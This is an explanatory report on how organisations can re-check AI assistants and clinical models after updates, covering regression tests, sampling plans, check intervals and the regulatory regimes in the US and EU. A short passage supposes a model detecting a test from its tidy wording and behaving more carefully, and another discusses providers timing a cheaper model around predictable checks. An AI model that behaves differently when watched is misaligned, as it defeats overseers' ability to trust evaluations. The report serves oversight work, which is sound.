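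Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this idea to test whether changes meant to make a model cheaper or faster have made it less accurate. They count the questions that only the old version gets right (b) and those that only the new version gets right (c). If the versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test, a one-sided form of McNemar's test from 1947, calculates the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

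Suppose both versions answer the practice's 400 questions, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 382 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 6 |

On the same 400 questions, the old version made 8 errors and the new one made 16. Only one version was right on 12 of the questions, and on 10 of those it was the old one. If the two versions were equally accurate, the old one would come out ahead on 10 or more of the 12 only 1.9% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. If the 8 and 16 errors had come from two separate sets of 400 questions, the corresponding probability would have been about 7%. The same table gives a compatibility score of 382/392, or 0.974, because the new version correctly answered 382 of the 392 questions that the old version got right.

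If updates typically produced this pattern, a test with 80% power would need about 460 questions put to both versions, rather than 900 separate questions for each. Staff have to look up the right answer only where the two versions disagree, but this doesn't show whether either version is good enough.

Kübler and colleagues ran the test on up to 25,282 benchmark questions. Simply rerunning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed whether its answer was right on 1.3% of them. Other changes that should have made no difference, such as using another type of processor, did so on up to 2.8%. The test correctly raised no alarm in these cases, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

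They also report detecting a real drop of only 0.3 percentage points, in a larger Llama model. That result is less secure than it sounds, because they combined the benchmarks in three ways and raised an alarm if any of them gave a probability below 5%. The lowest was 2.5%. The detection also took 20,282 questions, far more than the practice has.

One changed answer is weak evidence that a model has declined. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. The practice should therefore run each question several times before calling a changed answer a regression.

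Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness, then dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the set but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 questions whose results had changed because of one real alteration.

This shortcut is better suited to small changes to one model than to a switch to a new one. In Ma and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 updates, most regressions occurred on texts where the model had given the same answer in all 20 runs, and the shortcut would have removed those texts.

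### Choosing costly cases and running the new version silently

A random sample consists mostly of common questions, even if the expensive mistakes occur on rarer ones. If foreign income makes up a tenth of the practice's work, 50 random answers will include about five on that subject. Staff could instead check 25 answers on foreign income and 25 on everything else.

They have to correct for this choice when they estimate the overall error rate. Suppose they find three errors in the 25 foreign answers and none in the rest. The sample's error rate is 6%, but the estimate for all work is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 0% = 1.2%. Using 6% would make the assistant look much worse than it is, while using only 1.2% would obscure that about one in eight foreign answers may be wrong. The partners need separate error rates for foreign and other answers to decide where to rely on the assistant.

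The practice can also keep its advisers on the old version for a few weeks while software sends the same questions to the new one and stores its answers without showing them to advisers. At 100 questions a week, this produces the 460 pairs in less than five weeks, all from current work, and doesn't expose clients to the new version's mistakes. It requires the old version to still be available, so the practice has reason to start soon after the provider announces that version's retirement.

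Once a hospital's doctors act on a program's predictions, the hospital can no longer run it silently. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, say that the statistically best approach is then to withhold the predictions for a random selection of patients. They add that hospitals would have to examine the ethics first, since those patients might miss a useful warning. An accounting practice could do this more easily, by having advisers answer a random 5% of questions without the assistant.

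### Restoring reliance in stages

People can rely on an AI system partially while they gather evidence about it. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the engineer H. F. Dodge's solution to a similar problem in factories, where inspectors check goods on a conveyor belt. They check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check only a fraction of the items, and return to checking every item as soon as they find a defect.

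The practice could check every answer from a new version until 74 in a row were right, then one in ten at random. The plan would work as follows if staff corrected every mistake they found:

| True error rate | Average answers before 74 in a row are right | Average answers before sampling finds an error | Share of all answers checked | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 173 | 500 | 33% | 13 |
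| 4% | 488 | 250 | 70% | 12 |
| 10% | About 24,300 | 100 | 99.6% | 0.4 |

The staff don't need to know the error rate, because a worse assistant automatically gets more checks. An assistant with a 10% error rate would almost never leave the first stage. However, a single error in a sample also sends a good assistant back to full checking, even if its error rate is still 2%. The practice could soften this by returning to full checking only when a CUSUM chart of the sampled answers raises an alarm, but it would then respond more slowly to a decline.

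Advisers can also match each stage of trust to how much an error would matter. If they check 41 answers and find fewer than three errors, they might use the new version for first drafts that they will check anyway. They could wait until it passes the 452-answer test before sending its answers to clients with only occasional checks. Meanwhile, they could keep checking every answer on foreign income until they have a separate record of its accuracy on that subject.

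### When the right answer comes late or never

All these methods count errors, so they work only as fast as staff can recognise errors. A chart based on tax audits would be years behind. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle results that arrive late, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier outcome in the meantime. A hospital could judge a program that predicts 30-day survival by how well it predicts survival to day five. The practice could count citations of sections that don't exist or are no longer in force, and run a full test if such citations become more common.

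Other methods need no right answers. The simplest compare new inputs with earlier ones, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that such tests can be too sensitive and raise alarms when performance hasn't fallen.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that aims to flag only harmful changes. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The researchers draw many variants from this range, apply them to familiar cases, and record how far the predictions of the most divergent variant are from the model's usual ones. They repeat this on many samples to learn how much disagreement is normal. D3M raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases is unusually high. The researchers expect variants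 that agree on familiar cases to diverge on cases where the training data gave little guidance.

The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the cases have changed. Because D3M uses only the inputs, it can't detect when the right answers change but the inputs don't. If parliament changed a tax rate and clients went on asking the same questions, the variants would agree as much as before and all be wrong. D3M also needs access to the model's internals, so customers who rent a closed model can't use it.

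### Rare disasters, ageing tests and systems that recognise a test

Sampling is impractical for very rare mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 would ruin a client, staff would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no such mistake. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 750 hours, and the next update could make the result obsolete. The practice can write difficult questions to provoke known kinds of disastrous mistakes, but even if the system answers them all correctly, staff still won't know how likely it is to make kinds that nobody has thought of.

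A fixed set of test questions also goes out of date. If the right answer changes for 3% of questions each year, 12 of the 400 reference answers will be wrong after a year, more than the eight errors the assistant originally made. Staff would then mark some correct answers as errors and accept outdated ones. The questions can also stop being a fair test if staff keep rewriting the prompt until the assistant answers those particular questions correctly.

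Each quarter, the practice can replace some of the questions with ones from recently closed files. Scores from different quarters will then not be directly comparable, so the practice has to run both the old and new versions of the system on the updated set.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Even if the provider isn't cheating, a model might detect from a question's tidy wording that it is a test and answer it more carefully than an adviser's hurried note. More test questions of the same kind would only measure the careful behaviour more precisely. Staff can instead compare the test results with a random sample of answers from ordinary work. An error rate of 1% on the test and 4% in the sample could mean that the system behaves differently when tested, or that the ordinary questions are harder. To help tell which, staff can rewrite some test questions as hurried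 notes and see whether the assistant makes more mistakes.

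## How often to check again

Even a careful check shows the accounting practice only how its assistant performs at the time. If the partners wait a year before the next check, a bad update could spoil many months of advice, but if they check every week, the checks may cost more than the assistant saves.

Factory owners face the same choice with machines that can fail without anyone noticing. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the mathematics in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* calls their work classical and says such models assume that failures are found only by inspection. The practice is in roughly the same position after a silent update.

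### The best interval between checks

A simple version of the model needs four quantities: the cost of one check (c), the number of days between checks (τ), the average number of harmful changes per day (λ), and the loss for each day that a decline goes unnoticed (d). A harmful change can come at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. Then:

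cost per day = c ÷ τ + λ × d × τ ÷ 2

The first part is the cost of checking, which falls as checks become rarer. The second is the expected loss from declines, which rises. The sum is lowest when the two parts are equal:

best interval = √(2c ÷ (λ × d))

Suppose staff can run 50 closed files through the assistant and compare its answers with the known outcomes in two hours, at a cost of $200. Harmful changes happen twice a year and typically raise the error rate from 2% to 6%. At 100 answers a week, that is four extra mistakes a week. If each costs about $90 to fix, the practice loses roughly $50 a day until it finds the problem. The best interval between checks is then 38 days. The practice would spend about $1,900 a year on checks and lose about as much to errors from declines it had not yet detected, for a total of about $3,800.

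The formula slightly overstates the loss, because it counts separate damage from a second harmful change that happens before the next check. Correcting this gives an interval of 41 days between checks and nearly the same yearly cost.

Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than these costs do. If a day of decline cost $200 instead of $50, the best interval would halve to 19 days and the yearly cost would double to about $7,600. If a check cost $800 instead of $200, the interval would double to 76 days.

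Relying on the assistant is worthwhile only if it saves more than this $3,800, or 38 hours of an adviser's time at $100 an hour. Saving the practice an hour a week is enough, but saving half an hour a week is not, even if the assistant's answers are usually right.

Light users pay more per answer. An accountant who works alone and asks five questions a week would lose $2.50 a day from the same decline, so her best interval between checks is about 171 days. Her yearly cost is about $850, or more than $3 per answer, compared with about 73 cents for the practice.

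A check can also be too expensive to be worth making. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* bases a rule for this on the penalty costs and the chance of detecting an existing failure. In the practice's case, if a decline would otherwise last indefinitely, a perfect check is worth at most what a decline costs over the average gap between harmful changes, which is six months at $50 a day, or about $9,100. If the only available check cost more, the partners would have to consider whether they would still want the assistant after it had declined.

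### Checks that miss declines

So far the check has found every decline, which is generous for a test of 50 files. If staff raised an alarm at three or more errors, they would catch a rise to 6% only about 58% of the time. With a probability p of catching a decline at each check, the cost becomes:

cost per day = c ÷ τ + λ × d × τ × (1/p − 1/2)

If each check catches only half of the declines, a decline goes unnoticed for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The best interval falls from 38 days to 22, and the yearly cost rises to about $6,600. The practice could justify paying up to $600 for a perfect check, three times the price of this one. Improving the check may therefore be better than repeating it more often.

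This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a decline. But if the 50 files contain nothing about depreciation, every check will miss a decline on depreciation. If half of all declines were invisible in this way, the checks could find only one a year. The best interval would then lengthen to 54 days, and the other declines would continue until something else revealed them. The partners therefore need to know why their check misses declines before they change how often they run it.

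False alarms also add to the cost of checking. If 5% of checks raise one, and each leads to a $2,000 follow-up, they add an average of $100 to the cost of every check. This lengthens the best interval for an otherwise perfect check to 47 days.

*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the problem exactly for tests that take time and can give wrong results. In the simple model, a fixed delay between running a check and learning its result doesn't change the best interval, because it adds the same loss to every schedule. If the practice had to wait 30 days for each result, it would lose another $3,000 a year, however often it checked.

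### When the rate of change is unknown

The practice will rarely know how often harmful changes occur. The two monitoring studies by Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a typical endpoint changes from once to two or three times a year, but they don't show how many of the changes were harmful and don't cover tax law. The practice's own experience helps little at first, because even after a year without a harmful change, the true rate could be as high as three a year. At that rate, 5% of years would have no harmful changes.

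A bad guess isn't very expensive. If the practice checks every 38 days, expecting two harmful changes a year, and they actually come eight times a year or only once every two years, it will pay 25% more than it would with the best interval. A practice that can only narrow the rate to between one every two years and eight a year can therefore settle on 38 days.

*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a more cautious schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. This minimax schedule minimizes the worst possible expected cost. The paper also lets the rate of checking vary over time. The square-root rule then applies at each moment, so in a week when harmful changes are nine times as likely as usual, the practice should check three times as often.

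The stakes also vary over time, which an evenly spaced schedule doesn't account for. A tax assistant that does most of its work in January can do most of its damage then, so a check in late December is more useful than one in early February.

### Harm that money does not measure well

The formula assumes that a decline that lasts twice as long does twice as much damage. This is reasonable for mistakes that staff can correct later at a known cost, but it poorly describes the damage from an answer that bankrupts a client or leads a patient to take a dangerous dose.

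One can try to include such harm in d. Suppose that after a harmful change, one answer in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million. At 100 answers a week, this adds about $1,430 a day to the expected loss, and the best interval between checks falls to about a week. But a week-long decline would still carry a 1% chance of a loss that the practice might not survive. A small firm can't average such losses over many clients, as a large insurer can. When an answer could cause a loss this large, the practice has to check that answer before acting on it.

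### Schedules that others can predict

A fixed schedule is also less reliable if the provider knows it. A provider wanting to save on computing could serve a good model on the first of each month and a cheaper one afterwards. Even an honest software company might make repairs just before the day its largest customer always tests.

The practice could make its checks completely unpredictable by giving every day the same chance of a check. Some gaps would then be very long, and a decline would go unnoticed for a full average interval, on average, instead of half of one. Even with the best choice of average interval, the yearly cost would rise by 41%, to about $5,400.

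Checking on one random day in each period of about five weeks costs only 8% more than a fixed schedule. The provider could not predict the day, though if it spotted the check it could relax until the next period began. This is probably enough for most practices, since nobody has shown that providers watch for a particular customer's tests.

### Schedules, triggers and monitors

Checks triggered by events such as updates use information that a fixed schedule ignores. Suppose the provider announces four updates a year, and three out of four harmful changes arrive in an announced update. The rest are unannounced and occur once every two years on average. If the practice tests each announced update before relying on it, scheduled checks only need to catch the unannounced changes, so the best interval between scheduled checks doubles to 76 days.

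The table compares four plans under the assumption that staff test an update by comparing the new version's answers only with those of the version it replaces. These tests therefore miss declines that began earlier. A silent decline then lasts six months unless a scheduled check or an automatic monitor of the endpoint finds it first. The monitor detects half of the silent harmful changes immediately. It also raises two alarms a year in addition to those for announced updates, and each requires a similar test. The monitor costs almost nothing, as in Chauvin and colleagues' studies.

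| Plan | Checks a year | Cost of checks | Loss from undetected declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 38 days | 9.6 | $1,910 | $1,910 | $3,820 |
| Only after announced updates | 4 | $800 | $4,560 | $5,360 |
| After announced updates and every 76 days | 8.8 | $1,755 | $955 | $2,710 |
| The same with a monitor, and every 108 days | 9.4 | $1,875 | $675 | $2,550 |

Triggers alone do worst here because a single silent decline can last a long time. Adding a schedule cuts the cost by about half. Adding the monitor saves only another $160 because staff have to follow up its alarms, including the harmless ones. If the loss per day were four times as high, the monitor would save about $720.

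Update tests that compare the answers with known outcomes would also catch earlier silent declines. With such tests, checking only after updates would cost about $1,940 a year if the four updates were evenly spaced, and adding a separate schedule of checks would save almost nothing more. The practice would still need that schedule in case the provider went many months without announcing an update.

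The result also depends heavily on how soon a decline shows. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose symptoms appear some time after it fails, so its owner learns of the failure from the symptoms or from an inspection, whichever comes first. In the simple model with a fixed delay, scheduled checks are worth making only if the symptoms take longer to appear than the best interval between checks. A programmer whose code stops running within hours can therefore wait for symptoms, but a tax adviser whose mistakes surface in an audit years later needs scheduled checks.

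How the developer updates a system also limits the choice. Hatherley distinguishes conventional updating, which happens occasionally and with little monitoring, from dynamic updating, where developers monitor performance all the time but still release separate updates. In continuous updating, new data constantly feeds back into the model, so there are no separate releases to trigger a check, and users have to rely on a schedule or a monitor.

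### How often hospitals check

Hospitals have traditionally done most of their checking before a program goes into use. The usual final test has become external validation, which tries a model on data from places other than where it was developed. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object that passing this test on one or a few datasets doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere or be useful.

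They point out that many models use information about how a hospital operates as well as about patients' bodies. They would want to know how a program that predicted readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and procedures differ so much. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and then again at regular intervals. The hospital can first test the model on old records, then run a silent period in which it compares predictions with outcomes and adjusts the model.

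Youssef and colleagues borrow this approach from companies that continuously monitor and retrain many machine-learning models. They argue that local tests can also measure cost-effectiveness, disruption to staff and fairness, which depend on what doctors at that hospital do with a prediction. But they don't say how often to test or estimate the cost. A technology company often learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on a recommendation, while a hospital may need a doctor to read the patient's file to find out whether a prediction was right.

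Others agree that validation should be repeated but would keep external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues had already questioned whether one good external result is enough in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where its developers built it, and says researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. It also warns that validating a tool after deployment has its own difficulties.

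*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the test to the planned use. Local validation may show that a model works at one hospital, but external validation becomes particularly important if other hospitals will use it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that an immediate external test may be unnecessary if the original data were large and representative. It criticises journals that refuse to publish a new model without one, because this encourages researchers to run small or unrepresentative tests. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also emphasises the value of local evaluation.

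These positions are closer than the title of Youssef and colleagues' article suggests. A hospital choosing a product can learn something from how the product performed at ten other hospitals, but it still has to find out how the product performs on its own wards next year. The disagreement is mostly about which test should come first and who should run it.

Practical guidance does not specify an interval either. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry and hospital group, has published a template for evaluating sepsis programs, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. It has a "Monitoring Cadence" field for each measure, from the AUC to fairness between groups, but the section on testing before deployment leaves every one of these fields blank. The framework does suggest that hospitals set control limits in advance, so that a result outside them triggers an update. Limits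 for rare outcomes need care, because a small hospital's monthly figures will cross a narrow limit by chance.

Some evidence on intervals comes from a simulation with 112,972 stays at four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. The researchers trained sepsis models on the earlier patients, then compared an unchanged model with one they retrained as new patients arrived. In one test, which started in July 2020, during the pandemic, they retrained after every 6,000 patients, about every two months. By the end, the unchanged model had an AUC of 0.811 and the retrained one 0.868. In a second test, which started in January 2021 and used steps of 4,000 patients, the gap was smaller, with 0.853 for the unchanged model and 0.874 for the retrained one.

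The researchers concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be adequate for sepsis. But they chose the size of the steps arbitrarily and did not compare intervals, so their results don't show whether two months is better than one or six. Retraining at about this pace helped one kind of model but didn't reliably help the other, a neural network, and it lowered that network's AUC in the second test. Some of the researchers worked for a company that develops sepsis software.

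More frequent retraining doesn't always help, as a third test showed. The researchers changed the definition of sepsis partway through and kept adding patients labelled under the new definition to training records labelled under the old one. For most of the test, the retrained models did worse than the model that wasn't retrained. When the researchers relabelled all the old records first, retraining helped again, with an AUC of 0.877 against 0.852.

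### What a hospital's checks might cost

The biggest expense in checking a clinical program is often finding out what happened to the patients. Suppose clinicians paid $80 an hour review 200 records at 15 minutes each, so one check costs $4,000. If harmful changes come once a year and a decline costs $500 a day in wasted work and delayed treatment, the best interval between checks is 76 days. If software can take the outcomes from the hospital's records and a check costs only $200, the best interval falls to 17 days.

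The saving is real only if the recorded outcomes are good enough. Automatic checks that use a poor definition of sepsis, for example, might miss the same declines every time. A hospital could run automatic checks every few weeks and a clinical review a few times a year.

Retraining follows a similar calculation. If performance declines steadily, the developer already knows the system is getting worse and only has to decide when to retrain it. Suppose retraining and testing the new version cost $10,000, and each day of drift adds $1 to the daily loss. The best interval is √(2 × 10,000 ÷ 1), or about 141 days. Retraining sooner costs more than it saves. It also gives doctors a new version to learn, which is extra work that a developer who looks only at the AUC will overlook.

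### Trust as checking less often

In the inspection model, declines are accidental. Some game theorists instead consider a partner who behaves well until the other side stops checking. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) define trust as the behaviour of checking a partner less often once the partner has earned it. One of their examples is a shop's automated sales agent, which can recommend what suits the customer or push expensive products.

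They model the relationship as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both partners choose each round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other earns 2. If neither cooperates, neither earns anything. In the standard version, a partner gives up 0.25 to find out what the other did.

The players can follow five strategies. The first two are to always cooperate and to always defect. The third, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to pay for a check in every round. The fourth, the trusting cooperator, starts as tit-for-tat, but once its partner's cooperations outnumber its defections by three, it cooperates automatically and checks only a quarter of the rounds, chosen at random. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. The fifth exploits trusting cooperators by cooperating until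 they trust it and defecting from then on.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, because checking uses up a quarter of their gains. Two trusting cooperators earn about 46 each. A cheat who meets a trusting cooperator goes undetected for about four rounds and earns only about 10. But if the trusting player checks only one round in 50, the cheat goes undetected for about 31 rounds and earns about 64, more than by cooperating honestly. Occasional checks therefore protect a trusting player mainly by making cheating unprofitable.

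Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. The trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was large, players who never cooperate took over. Trust also did best when the stakes were moderate. When the stakes were very high and the relationship lasted only about 20 rounds, the cheats dominated, because the gain from a single betrayal could make up for everything they lost afterwards. In longer relationships, trust succeeded across a wider range of stakes.

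An intermediate amount of checking was best here too, as in the inspection model. But the two models address different problems. The practice wants to find an honest provider's accidental regression quickly. If the provider might save money at its customers' expense, the practice also wants it to know that somebody could be looking. Random checks are better for this second aim, which can be worth pursuing even while the checks find nothing.

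The strategy in the model never fully restores trust after a lapse. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) note this limitation in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, since people can rebuild trust. They suggest that allowing this might help cooperation last, but might also benefit cheats who behave well for a while and then cheat again. The assumption is too harsh for an accidental regression, because a corrected assistant can pass a new test.

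Perret and colleagues also let players make mistakes. A tit-for-tat player responds to an accidental defection by defecting, and cooperation can collapse. A trusting player overlooks accidents in the rounds it doesn't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of rounds. Checking in 4% of rounds instead of 25% increased cooperation in games with less temptation to cheat, but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma.

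Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the idea to users and AI developers. Developers choose whether to pay for safety, and users choose whether to adopt the product and how often to monitor it. The model has three stable outcomes: users avoid unsafe products, users adopt unsafe products, or users adopt safe ones. The third outcome is stable when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making it safe.

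In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When monitoring was cheap, developers still soon made safe products. At a medium cost, users checked less while products were safe, developers began to cut corners on safety, users checked more again, and the cycle repeated. When monitoring was expensive, users at first adopted the technology without checking it, developers exploited this, and most users eventually gave it up.

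These simulations use chosen payoffs, so their thresholds can't be converted into dollars or days. They also assume that users who monitor a product always learn whether it is safe. The accounting practice can't find that out so easily, and one customer's reaction may matter little to a large provider. Providers are deterred when many customers each do a little checking, or when a few publish what they find.

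### What one person can do without a test set

Somebody who uses an assistant at home has no closed files and no colleague to run tests. Suppose a check takes half an hour of her time, worth $15, a decline would cost her 50 cents a day, and harmful changes come twice a year. Her best interval is then about 105 days, at a total cost of about $105 a year. For everyday questions, a check every three or four months is enough, with extra checks after an update or a change in her own life.

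She can collect the questions as she goes. Whenever she learns the right answer to something she asked, from a doctor, a tax assessment or a repair that worked, she can save the question, the right answer and the date. After a year she might have ten questions about what she uses the assistant for. She should ask them in new conversations, without including the answers she learned later, and drop any whose right answer has changed.

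Ten questions can reliably reveal only a large decline. If the old version answered all of them correctly, she has a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake when the new one is wrong on 30% of such questions, and a 65% chance when it is wrong on 10%. Showing that a system is good enough takes many more cases than she is likely to have, so getting ten correct answers isn't a good reason to use the assistant for anything riskier.

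She can also check answers during ordinary use. If she rolls a die for each answer and looks up the answer whenever she rolls a six, she will check a random sample of about one in six. Checking answers that look odd helps her catch mistakes, but she learns little about the rest that way. If she finds a mistake, she can check every answer on that subject for a while.

When she can't judge an answer, she can ask a second assistant that runs on another company's model. If the two disagree, she has reason to look further. Their agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the same outdated rule.

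### What sharing checks saves

A test of a widely used assistant can serve many people. If 100 practices like the one in the example share the cost of each check, the best interval falls from 38 days to about four, and each practice's yearly cost, including its losses from undetected declines, falls from about $3,800 to about $380. If they shared the cost but still checked every 38 days, each would save nearly all of its spending on checks but still lose $1,900 a year to declines, so most of the remaining gain comes from finding problems sooner.

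Practices save less by sharing checks when they face different problems. Suppose half of the harmful changes affect every practice, such as a new model, and half affect only one, such as a new kind of client. Each practice still needs its own check every 54 days, which costs about $2,700 a year, including losses. Its part of the shared scheme adds $270. The total is about 22% less than the practice would pay alone, compared with 90% less when all the practices face the same problems.

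Practices would also have to agree on test questions that resemble all their work, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. A professional body could pay for the testing from membership fees and report results by subject, so that a practice with many foreign clients could see the results for that work as well as the overall score.

Even an informal exchange helps if people report enough detail. A message with the date, the product, the question and the correct answer lets another practice repeat the case in a few minutes, while "the assistant has got worse" gives them little to test. Reports of questions that the assistant still gets right are useful too, because otherwise people hear only about the failures.

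## Who has to re-validate, under law and developers' own rules

The accounting practice checks its assistant by choice and wouldn't be fined for stopping. Regulators have written rules or guidance on when medical devices, hiring software and bank models have to be tested again. The companies that develop the most powerful AI models have also written rules for themselves. These rules and guidance differ on four questions.

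| Regime | What calls for a new assessment? | Who tests? | Who learns of the change? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | A significant change outside the plan that the regulator accepted | The manufacturer | The regulator, and users through labelling and update notices | The manufacturer holds the change back |
| High-risk systems in the EU | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider, or an outside body for some products | Mainly the authorities | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and possibly a fine |
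| The most powerful general-purpose models, under an EU code | A material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The developer adds safeguards or restricts the model |
| Models at large US banks | Poor performance, or a change in the model, its use or the market | The bank or its consultants | The bank's own staff | The bank adjusts, recalibrates or rebuilds the model |
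| Developers' own safety policies | A large gain in capability, or a new way of deploying the model | The developer | Mainly the developer's own managers | The developer adds safeguards or delays release |

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. A manufacturer normally has to apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrains its sepsis program twice a year might therefore have to apply twice a year, and hospitals would use the older version while they waited.

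The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan contains the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

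Suppose the sepsis program's manufacturer plans to retrain it every six months on recent adult patients. The plan sets aside 5,000 patients for testing and requires each new version to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases without raising more false alarms than the old one. Only a version that meets both requirements can go straight to hospitals. A version for children would need a new submission because the plan covers only adults.

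The manufacturer therefore has to decide what counts as good enough before it sees any results. The accounting practice needed to do the same when it chose how much of its old record to keep, but nobody outside the firm held the partners to their choice.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will tell users about updates, and that they mention the plan in the labelling. This is useful, but a doctor who knows only that a program may change doesn't know which of its warnings to treat differently.

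The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the program. But the program may get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when a hospital switches to new diagnosis codes. Ferrario and Hatherley note that the FDA's approach pairs such plans with monitoring how programs perform in real use, which could detect such a decline. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But someone first has to connect the death to the program, and the records of a patient whose sepsis the program missed will look like those of any other patient who died of sepsis.

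### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data and human oversight.

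Under the EU AI Act, an update can make a new conformity assessment necessary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out the test in Article 3(23). A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use the modified system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

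When a system keeps learning after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. This exemption works much like the FDA's plan.

A manufacturer reassessing a changed product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself, but outside bodies assess some regulated products and some systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies or faces.

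How the test applies to ordinary updates is often unclear. CERRE gives the example of a shop that buys software to rank applicants for junior jobs. If the shop also starts using the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the shop has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the score needed to make the shortlist, it is harder to say whether the modification is substantial. Either change could make the software treat some groups of applicants worse.

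In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the language model inside the product with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. The accounting practice faces a similar change when an alias moves. Whether the vendor has to reassess depends largely on what it wrote in the first assessment, so providers can avoid later work by describing the expected changes broadly at the start. That is reasonable if they test the whole range, but a plan that allows for "a newer model" doesn't show how that model will perform.

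The test also applies to only one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. Suppose a planned update cuts the share of patients the first program rates as high-risk from 20% to 12%. The ward program now applies its looser limits to another 8% of patients and may warn nurses about some of them later than it would have before. The ward program's provider has changed nothing, and the first program's update was within its plan, so perhaps neither program needs a new assessment.

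The second provider might not know about the update. According to CERRE, the Act gives little guidance on how companies along the chain should notify one another of changes. It does require the instructions for a high-risk system to list the changes its provider has planned. A hospital can learn from these instructions that an update may come, but not when one has arrived.

Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point would together lower it by five points, though none might seem substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could have providers periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but says the benefit must be weighed against the extra work.

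Its main recommendation, however, is that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, because providers may otherwise avoid improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave CERRE's project support or input, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules. The argument still has some merit, because if a provider had to spend three months on paperwork before correcting an error, the error would stay in place during that time.

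### Monitoring in the EU, and when the duties begin

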